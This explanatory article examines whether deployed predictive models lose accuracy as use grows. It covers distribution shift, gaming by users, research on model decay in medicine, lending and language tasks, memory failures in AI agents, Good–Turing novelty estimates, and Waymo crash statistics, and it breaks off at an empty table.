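# Whether deployed algorithms lose accuracy as more people use them

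## What does it mean for accuracy to erode as use grows?

A predictive model is a computer program that uses facts about a case to guess something not yet known. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will default, hospitals to flag patients at risk of sepsis, and search engines to work out which page a person wants. Developers fit the model to past cases with known answers, test it on other cases held back from the same data, and then deploy it, meaning that people begin to act on its output. A product's advertised accuracy, the share of its guesses that are right, usually comes from that test. It therefore describes how the model performed on cases much like its training data, before anyone outside the developer had a reason to care about its output.

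People disagree about whether wide use makes a model less accurate or more accurate. Some argue that accuracy falls because more users bring stranger cases, and because people have more to gain from fooling a model that is used for more decisions. Others argue that accuracy rises because the model can learn from every query, click and correction. The product with the most users would then have the best model, which would attract still more users. Web search is the usual example of this second view.

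Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), an essay by Juan Mateos-Garcia, then head of innovation mapping at the British foundation Nesta, makes both claims. He described a race between what an algorithm learns from its decisions and the strange or manipulated cases that more decisions bring. His guess, which he called a prior, was that the "entropic forces" would win in the end, because no amount of data makes a complex and changing world perfectly predictable. But the impossibility of perfect prediction shows only that accuracy has a limit, and a model can approach that limit without later getting worse. The essay's mathematical appendix assumes that accuracy falls as decisions multiply. The companion paper, *To Err is Algorithm* (Mateos-Garcia, 2017), uses diminishing returns in accuracy and growing incentives to game popular algorithms to explain why an organisation might limit their use.

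Boing Boing's *Algorithmic decision-making* (2017), a reply to the essay, added that opponents degrade models whether or not entropy does. Viewers adapt to the tricks of advertising software, trading programs compete with rivals that developers keep improving, and extremists try to evade the filters that look for them. This argument is convincing wherever somebody gains by defeating the model, but it doesn't apply to something like a rainfall forecast, which has no such opponents.

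### The basic terms

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. The population of West Virginia was the model's *training distribution*, the mix of cases the training data came from. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. A Marylander from a demographic group that hardly exists in West Virginia would be an *unfamiliar case* (technically, an out-of-distribution input), meaning a kind of case that was absent or very rare in the training data.

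*Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it handles in use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of clinical systems, classifies these shifts using X for the inputs and Y for the correct answer.

- The inputs can change, P(X), while the same inputs still point to the same answers. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose buying habits vary with the season while fraudsters keep to their old methods.
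- The frequency of the answers can change, P(Y), as when fraud makes up a larger part of all payments than it did in the training data.
- The relation between inputs and answer can change, P(Y|X). When this happens over time it is *concept drift*. In *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) the example is a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

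It is easy to underestimate how much a change in the frequency of an outcome can affect a model's accuracy. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 1% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has about a 7% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with the disease to 10%, that chance rises to 47%, even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before. A model fitted before the epidemic will still estimate about 7%.

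Researchers don't use the term "concept drift" consistently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that those who study data streams often apply it to every kind of change. Here it is more useful to reserve the term for changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, because these require different fixes than new examples of an old relationship.

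*Gaming* means changing a model's inputs to get a better decision without changing the quality the model is meant to measure. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) explains that this is possible because algorithms estimate hard-to-measure qualities through proxies, which people can alter. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a family that buys books because a model of student success uses the number of books in the home. This is gaming if the books stay on the shelf, but the prediction may come true if the child reads them.

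The remaining terms describe what the developer does after deployment. A *frozen model* gets no updates, like a risk score that a hospital installs once and leaves alone. *Retraining* means periodically refitting the model on more recent data. For example, a bank might refit its fraud model every month. In *online learning*, the model updates as each new case and its outcome arrive, as when a spam filter adjusts each time a user moves a message to the junk folder.

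Retraining and online learning both need data on true outcomes, which can be slow to arrive. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that a bank may learn of a fraud only through a later chargeback, and of a loan default only months after lending the money. Until then, the bank cannot directly measure its model's current accuracy. Some organisations also have no plan to monitor their models. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

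### Three kinds of growth

When people say that a model "has been around for a while and everybody uses it now", they conflate three changes: time has passed since training, the model has reached more kinds of users and more places, and a larger share of the decisions in some field now depends on its output.

Deployment grows only through breadth and dependence. The passage of time is separate, since a hospital's risk score may become less accurate over the years even if the hospital never shares it with anyone. Breadth matters because new users can differ from the old ones. Adding ten million users of exactly the same kind would not change the mix of cases.

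Dependence works differently because it can change what the model is predicting. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app after a concert. If a few drivers take the route it predicts will be fastest, the prediction holds. If most of the crowd takes it, the road jams and the prediction is wrong, even though no driver tried to fool the app. Credit models have a similar problem, but applicants also have a motive. They can rearrange their finances to suit the model, and the more lenders rely on it, the more applicants gain by doing so.

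Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested age and breadth separately. They fine-tuned small language models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on real queries that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained each model on queries from one period, group of users or place, and tested it on queries from a different one. They then compared its answers with those of a twin model trained on data from the test period, group or place, using GPT-4o to judge which answer was better.

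Models that were only out of date lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on data from a different group of users (such as early adopters instead of late ones, or light users instead of heavy ones) lost about 87% and won 2%. Models trained on data from a different place lost 88% and won 1%.

These figures count how often a model lost a comparison, not how much accuracy it lost, so a model could lose nearly every comparison by a small margin and still be useful. The design also somewhat favours the ageing models, because the up-to-date twin drew on the earlier months as well as the recent ones and so shared much of its material with them, whereas the groups and places were separate. Still, the gap is wide enough to make it risky to infer the effect of new users from a study of ageing, or the reverse. By one of Seegmiller and Preum's measures, queries from different user groups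 were slightly more similar than queries from different periods, yet the losses between groups were twice as high. Leest and colleagues make the general point that the size of a detected shift is a poor guide to how much performance a model has lost.

They also describe a cause of decay unrelated to growth. A music service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. If a database fault replaces some users' activity with zeros, those users appear to have stopped listening, even though they are listening as much as ever. A growing company whose model gets worse has to rule out this sort of fault before it blames its new users.

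### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Overall accuracy is an average over cases of very different difficulty. Put every case into exactly one of three classes: ordinary (like the training data and honestly presented), unfamiliar, or gamed. Write *s* for the share of each class and *a* for the model's accuracy on it. Then

A = s(ordinary) × a(ordinary) + s(unfamiliar) × a(unfamiliar) + s(gamed) × a(gamed)

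where the shares add up to 1. This is true by definition. It is useful because growth acts mainly on the shares and learning mainly on the accuracies, so both of the opposed claims fit into one line. The numbers below are invented to show the mechanism.

| Kind of case | Share at launch | Accuracy at launch | Share after growth | Accuracy after growth, frozen | Accuracy after growth, with learning |
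|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 96% | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| Unfamiliar | 8% | 75% | 14% | 75% | 90% |
| Gamed | 2% | 30% | 6% | 30% | 60% |
| All cases | 100% | 93.0% | 100% | 89.1% | 93.0% |

At launch the model's overall accuracy is 0.864 + 0.060 + 0.006, or 93.0%. After growth the frozen model's accuracy is 0.768 + 0.105 + 0.018, or 89.1%. Its accuracy on each kind of case is the same, and only the mix of cases has changed. Gamed cases account for about 2.6 of the 3.9 points lost, although their share rose by only 4 points while the share of unfamiliar cases rose by 6. They have the larger effect because the model is 66 points less accurate on gamed cases than on ordinary ones, compared with 21 points less accurate on unfamiliar cases.

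If learning raises accuracy to 90% on unfamiliar cases and 60% on gamed cases, total accuracy returns to 93.0% (0.768 + 0.126 + 0.036). But gamed cases now produce about a third of all errors, up from a fifth at launch.

A 3.9-point fall in accuracy can change whether a task is worth giving to a model. According to Mateos-Garcia's essay, an unsupervised decision is worth making only if the odds of being right exceed the ratio of the penalty for an error to the reward for a correct answer. Those odds are about 13 to 1 at 93.0% accuracy and about 8 to 1 at 89.1%. If the penalty is ten times the reward, the task was worth giving to the model at launch but no longer is.

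Ageing could have produced the same drop. If the mix had stayed as it was at launch and concept drift had cut accuracy on ordinary cases from 96% to 91.7%, the total would again have been 89.1%. The overall figure therefore can't be used to determine whether a changing mix or ageing caused the drop. Measurements of how fast real models age vary a great deal.

Cai and colleagues devised a way to tell such histories apart with real data. They reweight the cases from both settings to resemble a shared population, roughly the people who could plausibly have come from either one. They then split the loss of performance into three parts, which come from an increase in familiar cases that were always hard, a changed relation between inputs and answers within the shared population, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent in training. Developers can address the first by giving hard cases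 more weight in the old data. The second may require fresh answers or new inputs, and the third requires examples of the rare or absent cases.

That split has no separate term for gaming. Gaming would show up mostly as a changed relation, because an application that looks the same as before now comes from a riskier applicant. The weighted sum counts gaming separately from unfamiliar cases because people who game a model can change their behavior in response to a repair. Whether a designer can anticipate that response is a question for the theory of gaming.

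Average accuracy can also hide large losses in small groups. If accuracy falls from 96% to 50% for 2% of users, overall accuracy drops by less than one percentage point. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore proposes searching for subgroups with large losses, after an expert has set the smallest group size and the smallest loss that matter in practice.

### Error rates and numbers of errors

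A model that errs in 0.1% of 1 million uses makes 1,000 errors. If its error rate falls to 0.05% while use grows to 100 million, it makes 50,000. The error rate has halved, but there are fifty times as many errors for people to report. A rising number of known failures is therefore weak evidence that a model is getting worse, though the number matters more than the rate to the people harmed.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, are one example. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* reports a test that the start-up Oumi ran for The New York Times on 4,326 searches. The answers were accurate 85% of the time in October, when the system ran on Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Because the model changed, the gain isn't evidence that the system learned from users. Yet Google handles more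 than 5 trillion searches a year, and Oumi estimated that the answers contained tens of millions of errors an hour.

That count depends heavily on how many searches produce an AI Overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. At an error rate of 9%, there would be about 51 million errors an hour if every search produced an AI Overview, and about 26 million if half of them did. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found an AI Overview for only 13.7% of trending queries, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Trending queries are not a sample of all searches, but if 13.7% held generally, the same error rate would give about 7 million errors an hour.

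The error rate is also open to doubt. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that the test questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of deliberately tricky questions, each of which at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary screening. Another AI system checked the answers and could make mistakes, and Google can return different answers to identical searches seconds apart. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Multiplying an error rate from unusually hard questions by the number of everyday searches will probably overstate the number of errors.

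## How much accuracy does a model lose if nobody updates it?

Researchers usually study a frozen model by taking years of old records, training the model on an early period and testing it on later records. Results range from almost no loss over several years to sudden failure after about one year. The size of the loss depends on the task, the type of model and how the researchers define a loss.

### The 91% figure

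Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) reported in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that models degraded in 91% of the cases they tried. Later papers on medical AI cite the study as evidence that most models degrade.

They used 32 datasets from four industries: flight delays at 15 US airports, the next-day closing prices of 11 stocks, the delays before patients' examinations at 4 outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four common types of model on each dataset (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks), which gave 128 pairs of model and dataset. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation they picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They then calculated the relative error:

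E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A relative error of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and 2 means its error has doubled. The researchers wanted to know whether models fail even when nothing in the data would alarm their users, so they kept only pairs in which the new model explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome and left out datasets with abrupt jumps.

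Some models got worse gradually, with their error rising no faster than linearly. Others failed suddenly after a long period of good accuracy. A neural network trained on the weather data was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply. In other pairs, the model stayed reasonably accurate on average, but the gap between its better and worse deployments widened, so an alarm set on average error would not have detected the problem. Errors also rose and fell with the seasons in some pairs, and a weather model trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

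The 91% is hard to interpret because the article gives no rule for what counted as degradation. Its only threshold comes in the discussion, where Vela and colleagues treat a model as accurate while its error stays below double the original. The article also gives no average size for the loss. Even a doubled error can mean very different things. If a model explained 90% of the variation when new, doubling its error leaves it explaining 80%, which may still be useful. If it explained 70%, doubling its error leaves it explaining only 40%. (Both sums assume that the outcome varies as much as before.)

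Flights and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so the 91% mostly describes flight delays and share prices. Share prices also pose a particular problem for some of these models. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price higher than the highest in its training year, and it will fail if the stock keeps rising. That problem has little relevance to a model that reads X-rays, for example. The healthcare data covered waiting times and contained no diagnoses.

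Some models didn't degrade at all. Ridge regression stayed accurate for years on the same weather data on which the neural network failed. A frozen model's expected error can change only if the mix of cases or the relation between inputs and answers changes, so something in the data must have changed for the neural network to fail. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the result as evidence that ageing is separate from drift in the data. Their comparison does show that the same change can make one model fail and leave another accurate, so a company can't predict how fast its model will age from its data alone.

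### Separating an older model from a harder test

A model's score can fall over the years because the model is out of date or because the newer cases are harder for any model. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) separates these causes by holding the test period fixed and varying the age of the training data.

One task was to guess from a tweet whether the politician who wrote it was a Republican or a Democrat. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a drop of 43 points. (These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false positives.) A model trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on the 2020 test, so about 13 points of the drop came from the test being harder and about 30 from the age of the training data.

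Luu and colleagues turned this comparison into a single number, the temporal degradation score. Write S(t′→t) for the score on period t of a model trained on period t′. Then

D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

The term in brackets is the performance gap between the mismatched model and one trained on the test period itself. The sign term makes D negative for models trained before the test period and positive for models trained after it, so one straight line can fit both. The slope of that line is the number of points lost per year of mismatch, and the final score is the average slope over all test periods.

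The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on eight tasks. It lost 7.72 points a year when predicting a politician's party from a tweet, and 5.46 when guessing which of three news outlets had published an article. It lost only 0.26 when predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. Losses also varied between tasks that used the same kind of text. Deciding whether a name in a tweet belonged to a person, a place or an organisation had a loss of just 0.96 points a year. Politicians' tweets change with the news, while names look much the same from year to year. The party data also went from more than two Republican tweets for each Democratic one in 2015 to the reverse by 2020.

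These figures are more useful as history than as a guide to current systems, because GPT-2 is far weaker than today's language models. In Seegmiller and Preum's more recent tests, out-of-date models lost only slightly more comparisons than they won. The score also assumes a steady loss, so it would poorly describe the sudden failures in the weather data.

### Losses in hospitals and lending

In a more recent medical study, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (January 2026), Xiong, Guo and colleagues tested models that estimate a psychiatric patient's risk of attempting suicide within a year. They trained the models on records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and tested them there and at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina.

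They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who went on to attempt suicide than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They defined the loss as the share of a fresh model's advantage over guessing that an older model no longer has:

loss = (AUC of fresh model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of fresh model − 0.5)

The loss depended heavily on the training method. *Pooling* means training on all the records up to a given year. *TransGLM* fits the current year but also uses information from earlier years that resemble it. *Maximin* optimizes for the worst case across all the past years. *ADAPT*, the researchers' own method, also optimizes for a worst case, but only over mixtures of past and present models that still predict current cases well. The last column is approximate because it applies the eight-year loss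 to each method's average AUC when new.

| Training method | AUC when new | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years | Approximate AUC after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% | 0.76 |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 0.74 |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% | 0.72 |
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% | 0.79 |

Models trained on a single year of records lost more than 17% after eight years. Maximin had the smallest eight-year loss, but mostly because its accuracy was low from the start. An eight-year-old ADAPT model was still more accurate than a new Maximin model. A low rate of decay is therefore a poor reason to choose a model unless the model was accurate to begin with.

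At Duke, the two-year loss was 2.6% for ADAPT and 11.5% for models trained on a single year, while TransGLM lost 24.8% after eight years. ADAPT's results deserve some caution because its inventors ran the comparison. The figures for pooling are a better guide to ordinary practice. Pooling lost 12.1% of its advantage over guessing in eight years, a slow decline that lowers AUC by less than 0.04.

Averages like these can hide a few bad years, though. A model trained on pooled records up to 2019 scored 0.888 on records from 2020, while one trained on records up to 2015 scored 0.824. American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in late 2015, so the older model had been trained almost entirely on codes that doctors no longer used.

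AUC also misses one kind of decay, because it measures only whether a model ranks patients correctly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their *calibration* got worse, meaning that their predicted risks no longer matched how often the injury occurred. A hospital that treats everyone above a 10% risk would then treat the wrong number of people, even if the patients were ranked correctly. The review also covers models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals and remained effective for more than a year before gradually declining.

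The loss is larger in lending. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a default model on loans issued before 2010 and left it unchanged through 2018. Its AUC averaged 0.608, against 0.661 for a model they retrained every year. By Xiong and colleagues' formula, that is a loss of about a third. Some of the gap may come from the amount of training data rather than the model's age, because the frozen model learned from less than three years of early loans and the later training sets would have been larger if lending grew. The preprint still contains drafting marks, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

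### Agents that get worse with use

All of these models give the same answer to the same input no matter how long they have been running. An AI *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks over many sessions, can come to answer the same input differently because it keeps a memory, which can change even while the model's weights (the numbers set in training) stay frozen.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure this. They generated 50 sessions of conversation between a user and an assistant, planted facts in them, and questioned the agent at ten points between sessions 8 and 50. They tried ten memory systems with several models and found four ways memory went wrong.

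- **Facts disappeared when the agent condensed its notes.** With a memory that summarises past sessions, 88% of the planted facts were missing by session 50 when GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, and 56% when the newer GPT-6 Luna did. Part of this isn't ageing, because the count includes facts that the agent never wrote down.
- **Similar facts crowded out the right one.** A memory that keeps the full text and searches it lost nothing, yet accuracy on the facts fell by 37 percentage points between the first and last checkpoints with both models. The agent seldom admitted that it didn't know, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to somebody else.
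- **The agent used old values.** With a system called MemoryOS, it gave an outdated value for 78% to 87% of the facts that had changed, depending on the model.
- **Maintenance did damage.** In one memory that rewrites itself, replacing the model that maintained it (Claude Haiku 4.5) at session 30 left 64 percentage points fewer of the stored facts in memory than in an identical run without the replacement.

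A newer model helped most when the agent managed its own notes. The share of missing facts fell from 76% with GPT-4o mini to 9% with GPT-6 Luna. A newer model made no difference to the crowding in the full-text memory, because it can't use a passage that the search doesn't find.

These losses are a poor guide to how much accuracy assistants lose in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately filled the conversations with lookalike facts. Accuracy was even lower when they replaced direct questions with tasks that required a remembered fact without mentioning it, such as drafting an email to the user's gym.

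AgingBench measures an agent's age in sessions instead of years, so it comes closer than the other studies here to testing whether accuracy falls as the number of users grows. An agent that someone uses every day will reach its fiftieth session long before one that someone uses once a month. But this is heavier use by one person, and other people's use doesn't affect the agent if their agents have separate memories.

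### Moving a model to a new hospital

A model can also lose accuracy as soon as it is used somewhere new. The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold it to hundreds of hospitals. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used fixed coefficients, so every hospital got the same formula.

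Epic's own studies at three sites put the AUC of its sepsis model between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The paper's counts imply that only about one in eight patients flagged by the model had sepsis.

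An unknown part of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 comes from a difference in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis, rather than from moving the model. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

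Results from other hospitals suggest that the model's accuracy depends on where it is used. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to something other than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from the average how well the model would work on its own patients.

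Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is weaker evidence for local training than it looks, because Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model and a different definition of sepsis, and nobody can say how much each change contributed to the gain. The new version's performance still varied a lot between institutions, and it still produced many false alarms.

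Moving a model to a new site doesn't always make it less accurate. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke, in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Its AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 over 205,005 visits.

The suicide-risk models from Boston had mixed results at Duke. When Xiong and colleagues tested pooled models on records from the year their training data ended, the average AUC was higher at Duke (0.818) than in Boston (0.800). On records from 2020 alone, older pooled models averaged 0.846 in Boston and 0.771 at Duke. There was no model trained at Duke for comparison, so the lower score could mean either that the models worked less well at a new site or that Duke's patients were harder to predict that year.

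### Google Flu Trends and the missing measurement

In real products, age and place are rarely the only things that change. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. By the winter of 2012–13, its estimates had reached more than double the official figures. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011.

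The usual explanation for the overestimates was that alarming news about flu had led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues thought this might have contributed but couldn't account for more than two years of overestimates. They thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. The search engine had begun to suggest related search terms and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could lead people without flu to search for it. Google had updated the flu model in 2009, but that didn't protect it from later changes to the search engine that supplied its data.

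Neither this case nor the controlled studies show what happens when the number of users grows. Vela, Luu, Xiong, Rahman and their co-authors ran their models on old records. Nobody had acted on the predictions, so nobody had a reason to game them. Epic's model was in real use, but Wong and colleagues tested it at one health system, so their result can't show whether it became less accurate as more hospitals bought it. Wide use could also do damage in a separate way, because staff who act on a model's alerts may change the outcomes from which a later version would learn.

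The studies of frozen models are also designed to exclude learning. Luu et al. and Xiong et al. measured decay as the gap between an old model and one trained on fresh data, so that gap is also the gain from retraining. A hospital with an eight-year-old pooled model could recover the 12.1% it had lost if it had recent records with known outcomes.

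## Do more users bring more cases the model has never seen?

More use brings more unfamiliar cases almost by definition, but overall accuracy depends on their share of all cases, which can fall even as their number rises. A statistical method can estimate that share using only a log of past cases.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The British statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. Suppose a company runs a chatbot for customer questions and sorts all the questions so far into kinds. Then

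P(next question is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of questions so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have come up exactly once. If the log holds 10,000 questions and 500 kinds have come up only once, the chance that the next question is of a new kind is about 5%.

This works because the next customer's question is in nearly the same position as a question picked at random from the log and compared with the other 9,999. The picked question is new to the rest of the log if it is the only one of its kind, which is true of 500 of the 10,000 questions, or 5%. The next customer's question therefore has about a 5% chance of being new.

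If kind *i* has probability pᵢ, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in N cases is Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), which is the chance that a case is of a kind absent from N − 1 earlier ones. The argument doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is, but it does assume that every case, including the next, comes independently from the same unchanging population.

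What growth does to this chance depends on how many rare kinds there are. Many populations are heavy-tailed, with a few very common kinds and a great many rare ones. Suppose the number of distinct kinds seen, K, grows as the square root of the number of cases:

K(N) = c√N, so the chance of a new kind is dK/dN = c / (2√N)

With c = 10, the figures are as follows.

| Cases seen | Distinct kinds seen | Chance that the next case is of a new kind |
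|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.05% |

Each time use grows 100-fold, the number of kinds of case the model has processed grows tenfold, but the next case is a tenth as likely to be of a new kind.

A frozen model gets none of this benefit. If the developers train it only on the first 10,000 questions, 5% of all later questions will be of a kind not in its training data, however many people use it. Over the next 990,000 questions, that comes to about 49,500 unfamiliar cases. A model that learned each new kind of question the first time it came up would get only 9,000.

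Assuming that the model learns from a single example is optimistic, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the model needs two examples of a kind, the share of questions it isn't ready for is 7.5% after 10,000 questions and 0.75% after a million. These shares are 1.5 times as large as when one example is enough, but they fall just as fast.

The conclusion depends much more on the square-root assumption. If the number of kinds grows as N^β, the chance that the next case is a new kind falls as N^(β−1). A 100-fold increase in use cuts that chance by 90% when β is 0.5, but by only 37% when β is 0.9. So with a heavy enough tail, new kinds can keep appearing at nearly the old rate for a very long time, even in a population that never changes.

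### New populations and a changing world

The estimate fails when new cases come from a different source than the logged ones. Suppose the chatbot has reached a novelty rate of 0.5% and its owner launches it in another country, where 20% of questions are of kinds it has never seen. If the new country supplies a tenth of all traffic, the overall rate rises to 2.45% (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20%), which the company could not have predicted from its old log.

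The rate then falls again as the model learns about the new country, so it depends heavily on how often the company expands. Suppose the company serves *m* countries of equal size that have no kinds of question in common. Each has supplied N/m cases, so the chance that a case is of a new kind is c / (2√(N/m)), which depends only on the number of cases *per country*. Doubling use within the existing countries cuts this rate by 29%, but doubling use by doubling the number of countries doesn't cut it at all. Real countries share many kinds of question, so this is close to a worst case, but it shows why the total number of users is a poor guide to how much a model has left to learn.

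New kinds of cases can also appear as the world changes. If 2% of each day's questions concern a product or event from that same day, the novelty rate can't fall below 2%, however much the model has already been used. But this doesn't make the rate rise with the number of users.

### The share of Google searches that are new

In 2007 Udi Manber, then a vice president of engineering at Google, said that 20% to 25% of its search queries were ones Google had never seen before. The company put the share at 15% in 2013 and gave the same figure in 2017 and 2019.

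The share therefore fell at first and then stayed about level while the number of searches kept growing. Under the square-root rule, it should have kept falling. If the total number of searches to date had quadrupled between 2013 and 2019, for example, the share should have dropped from 15% to 7.5%. The natural explanation is that the world changes. People search for today's news and this year's products, and they now also speak their queries or type them as full sentences. A very heavy tail could also produce almost the same result. With β at 0.9, quadrupling the number of searches would lower the share only from 15% to 13%, a difference that might not show up in Google's round number. It is also unclear from Google's statements whether a new misspelling of an old query counts as new.

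A new string of words isn't necessarily an unfamiliar case either. Someone who asks for the weather in a small town on a particular date may be the first person to type those words, but requests for the weather are very common. Google made its 2019 statement when it announced BERT, a language model that interprets the words of a query in context, so that the search engine depends less on having seen the same query before. The 15% therefore overstates how often Google receives a truly unfamiliar query. The figures don't support the idea that wider use makes new queries a larger share of the total.

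### Waymo's crash rates as its driving grew

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has grown both by driving more in its old cities and by entering new ones. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund.)

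Crash rates are an imperfect measure of a model's accuracy, because most mistakes by driving software cause no crash and other drivers cause many of the crashes that do happen. But crash rates capture the errors with the worst consequences, and Waymo publishes its figures every few months.

The table shows those figures over two years. They cover only *rider-only* miles, with no human driver in the car, and the percentages compare Waymo with human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* reports the figures at 22 million miles. Harvey (2025), in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, reports the peer-reviewed results at 56.7 million, and Tangermann, in *Wreck Less*, reports the results at 96 million. The September 2025 mileage comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and the percentage from press accounts.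 The last three rows come from current and earlier editions of Waymo's safety page.

| Data to | Miles (millions) | Fewer serious-injury crashes than humans | Fewer injury crashes than humans | Injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 22.2 | – | 73% | – | – |
| Published May 2025 | 56.7 | 85% | – | – | – |
| June 2025 | 96 | 91% | – | – | – |
| September 2025 | 127 | about 90% | – | – | – |
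| December 2025 | 170.7 | 92% | 82% | 0.71 | 3.90 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 94% | 82% | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 95% | 82% | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The apparent steady improvement in the serious-injury column rests on very few crashes. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had been in three crashes with a serious injury or a death by December 2025 and still three by June 2026, when human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone spans roughly 77% to 98% for the December reduction and 85% to 99% for June's. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

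Injury crashes are more informative because there are more of them. Each report pools all the miles since the service began, so years of older driving would dilute a recent change. Subtracting one report from the next separates out the newer driving. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The middle row includes all of Atlanta's miles up to March, because Waymo first added that city to the comparison then.

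| Miles | Number (millions) | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
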